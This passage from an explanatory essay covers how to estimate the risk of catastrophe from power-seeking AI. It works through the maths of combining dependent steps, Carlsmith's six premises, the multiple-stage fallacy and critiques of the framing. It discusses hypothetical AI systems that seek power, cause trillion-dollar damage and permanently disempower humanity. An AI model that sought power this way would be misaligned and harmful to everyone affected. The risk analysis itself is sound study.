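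In this story, the AI systems' own actions are limited, and frightened governments do most of the damage. Such a catastrophe would not depend on the argument's claim that a wider set of options leads to an extreme plan. Some responses to overreach could also make matters worse, which is why Barak prefers narrow restrictions that target measurable risks over broad restrictions.

### Combining the steps

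Six independent steps that are each 80% likely have a 26% chance of all holding, as calculated at the start. At 50% each, the chance is 1.6%. But the argument's steps aren't independent, because greater capability can help a system conceive of a plan, find a path, gain access and overcome resistance.

Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes highly capable, and that each step has a 95% chance of holding if it does and a 65% chance if it doesn't. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance that all six hold rises to 41%. The table also covers steps that average 50%, with chances of 90% and 10% in the two cases.

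| How capability affects the steps | Steps average 80% | Steps average 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, so the steps are independent | 26% | 1.6% |
| Makes all six more likely | 41% | 27% |
| Makes three more likely and three less likely | 24% | 0.07% |

Dependence can also lower the total, as in the bottom row. If better training improves a system's goals along with its abilities, or if capable AI helps defenders more than attackers, some steps become less likely as others become more likely.

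Carlsmith's report of April 2021 is a worked example of this kind of estimate. Its six premises divide the problem differently. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build and afford AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the value of power.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use.
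4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers almost everyone.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

The gap between a harmful overreach and a permanent loss falls mostly between Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, rather than treating them as independent. This gave the estimate of about 5% mentioned earlier, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. If all six premises were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 61% to give 5%, or about 68% to give 10%. Raising each probability by seven percentage points, which is well within the uncertainty of any such judgement, is therefore enough to double the result.

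Splitting an argument into many steps can also make it look less likely than it is, an error that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone is reluctant to go above 80% for any step and gives each one 80%, they will get 26% from six steps but only 7% from twelve, even if both versions describe the same events. A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* guessed that this fallacy explained why their estimate differed from the one in Carlsmith's report.

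Conditional probabilities avoid the error only if people imagine the conditions properly, which Carlsmith acknowledges may be difficult. To judge his fifth premise, for instance, readers must imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. In that world, existing safeguards would have failed badly, but governments would also be far more alarmed than they are now.

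Another objection is that the list of steps describes only one way to fail. If three independent routes to catastrophe each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 27%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's framing may bias estimates downwards because it asks how a catastrophe could happen, instead of how people could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state required six independent successes at 80% each, people would reach it only 26% of the time, so multiplying the steps would make safety look unlikely. Neither framing is correct by default, because some safeguards work even when others fail, and a single effective one can stop a particular plan.

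Nielsen objects to any single "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make. He became frustrated when people at AI companies quoted such figures fatalistically, as if their own decisions could not change the risk. Examining the premises separately is more useful for guiding those decisions than a single overall probability. Two people who both put the risk at 10% may disagree about whether developers can control a system's goals or whether governments would respond in time, and those disagreements call for different precautions.
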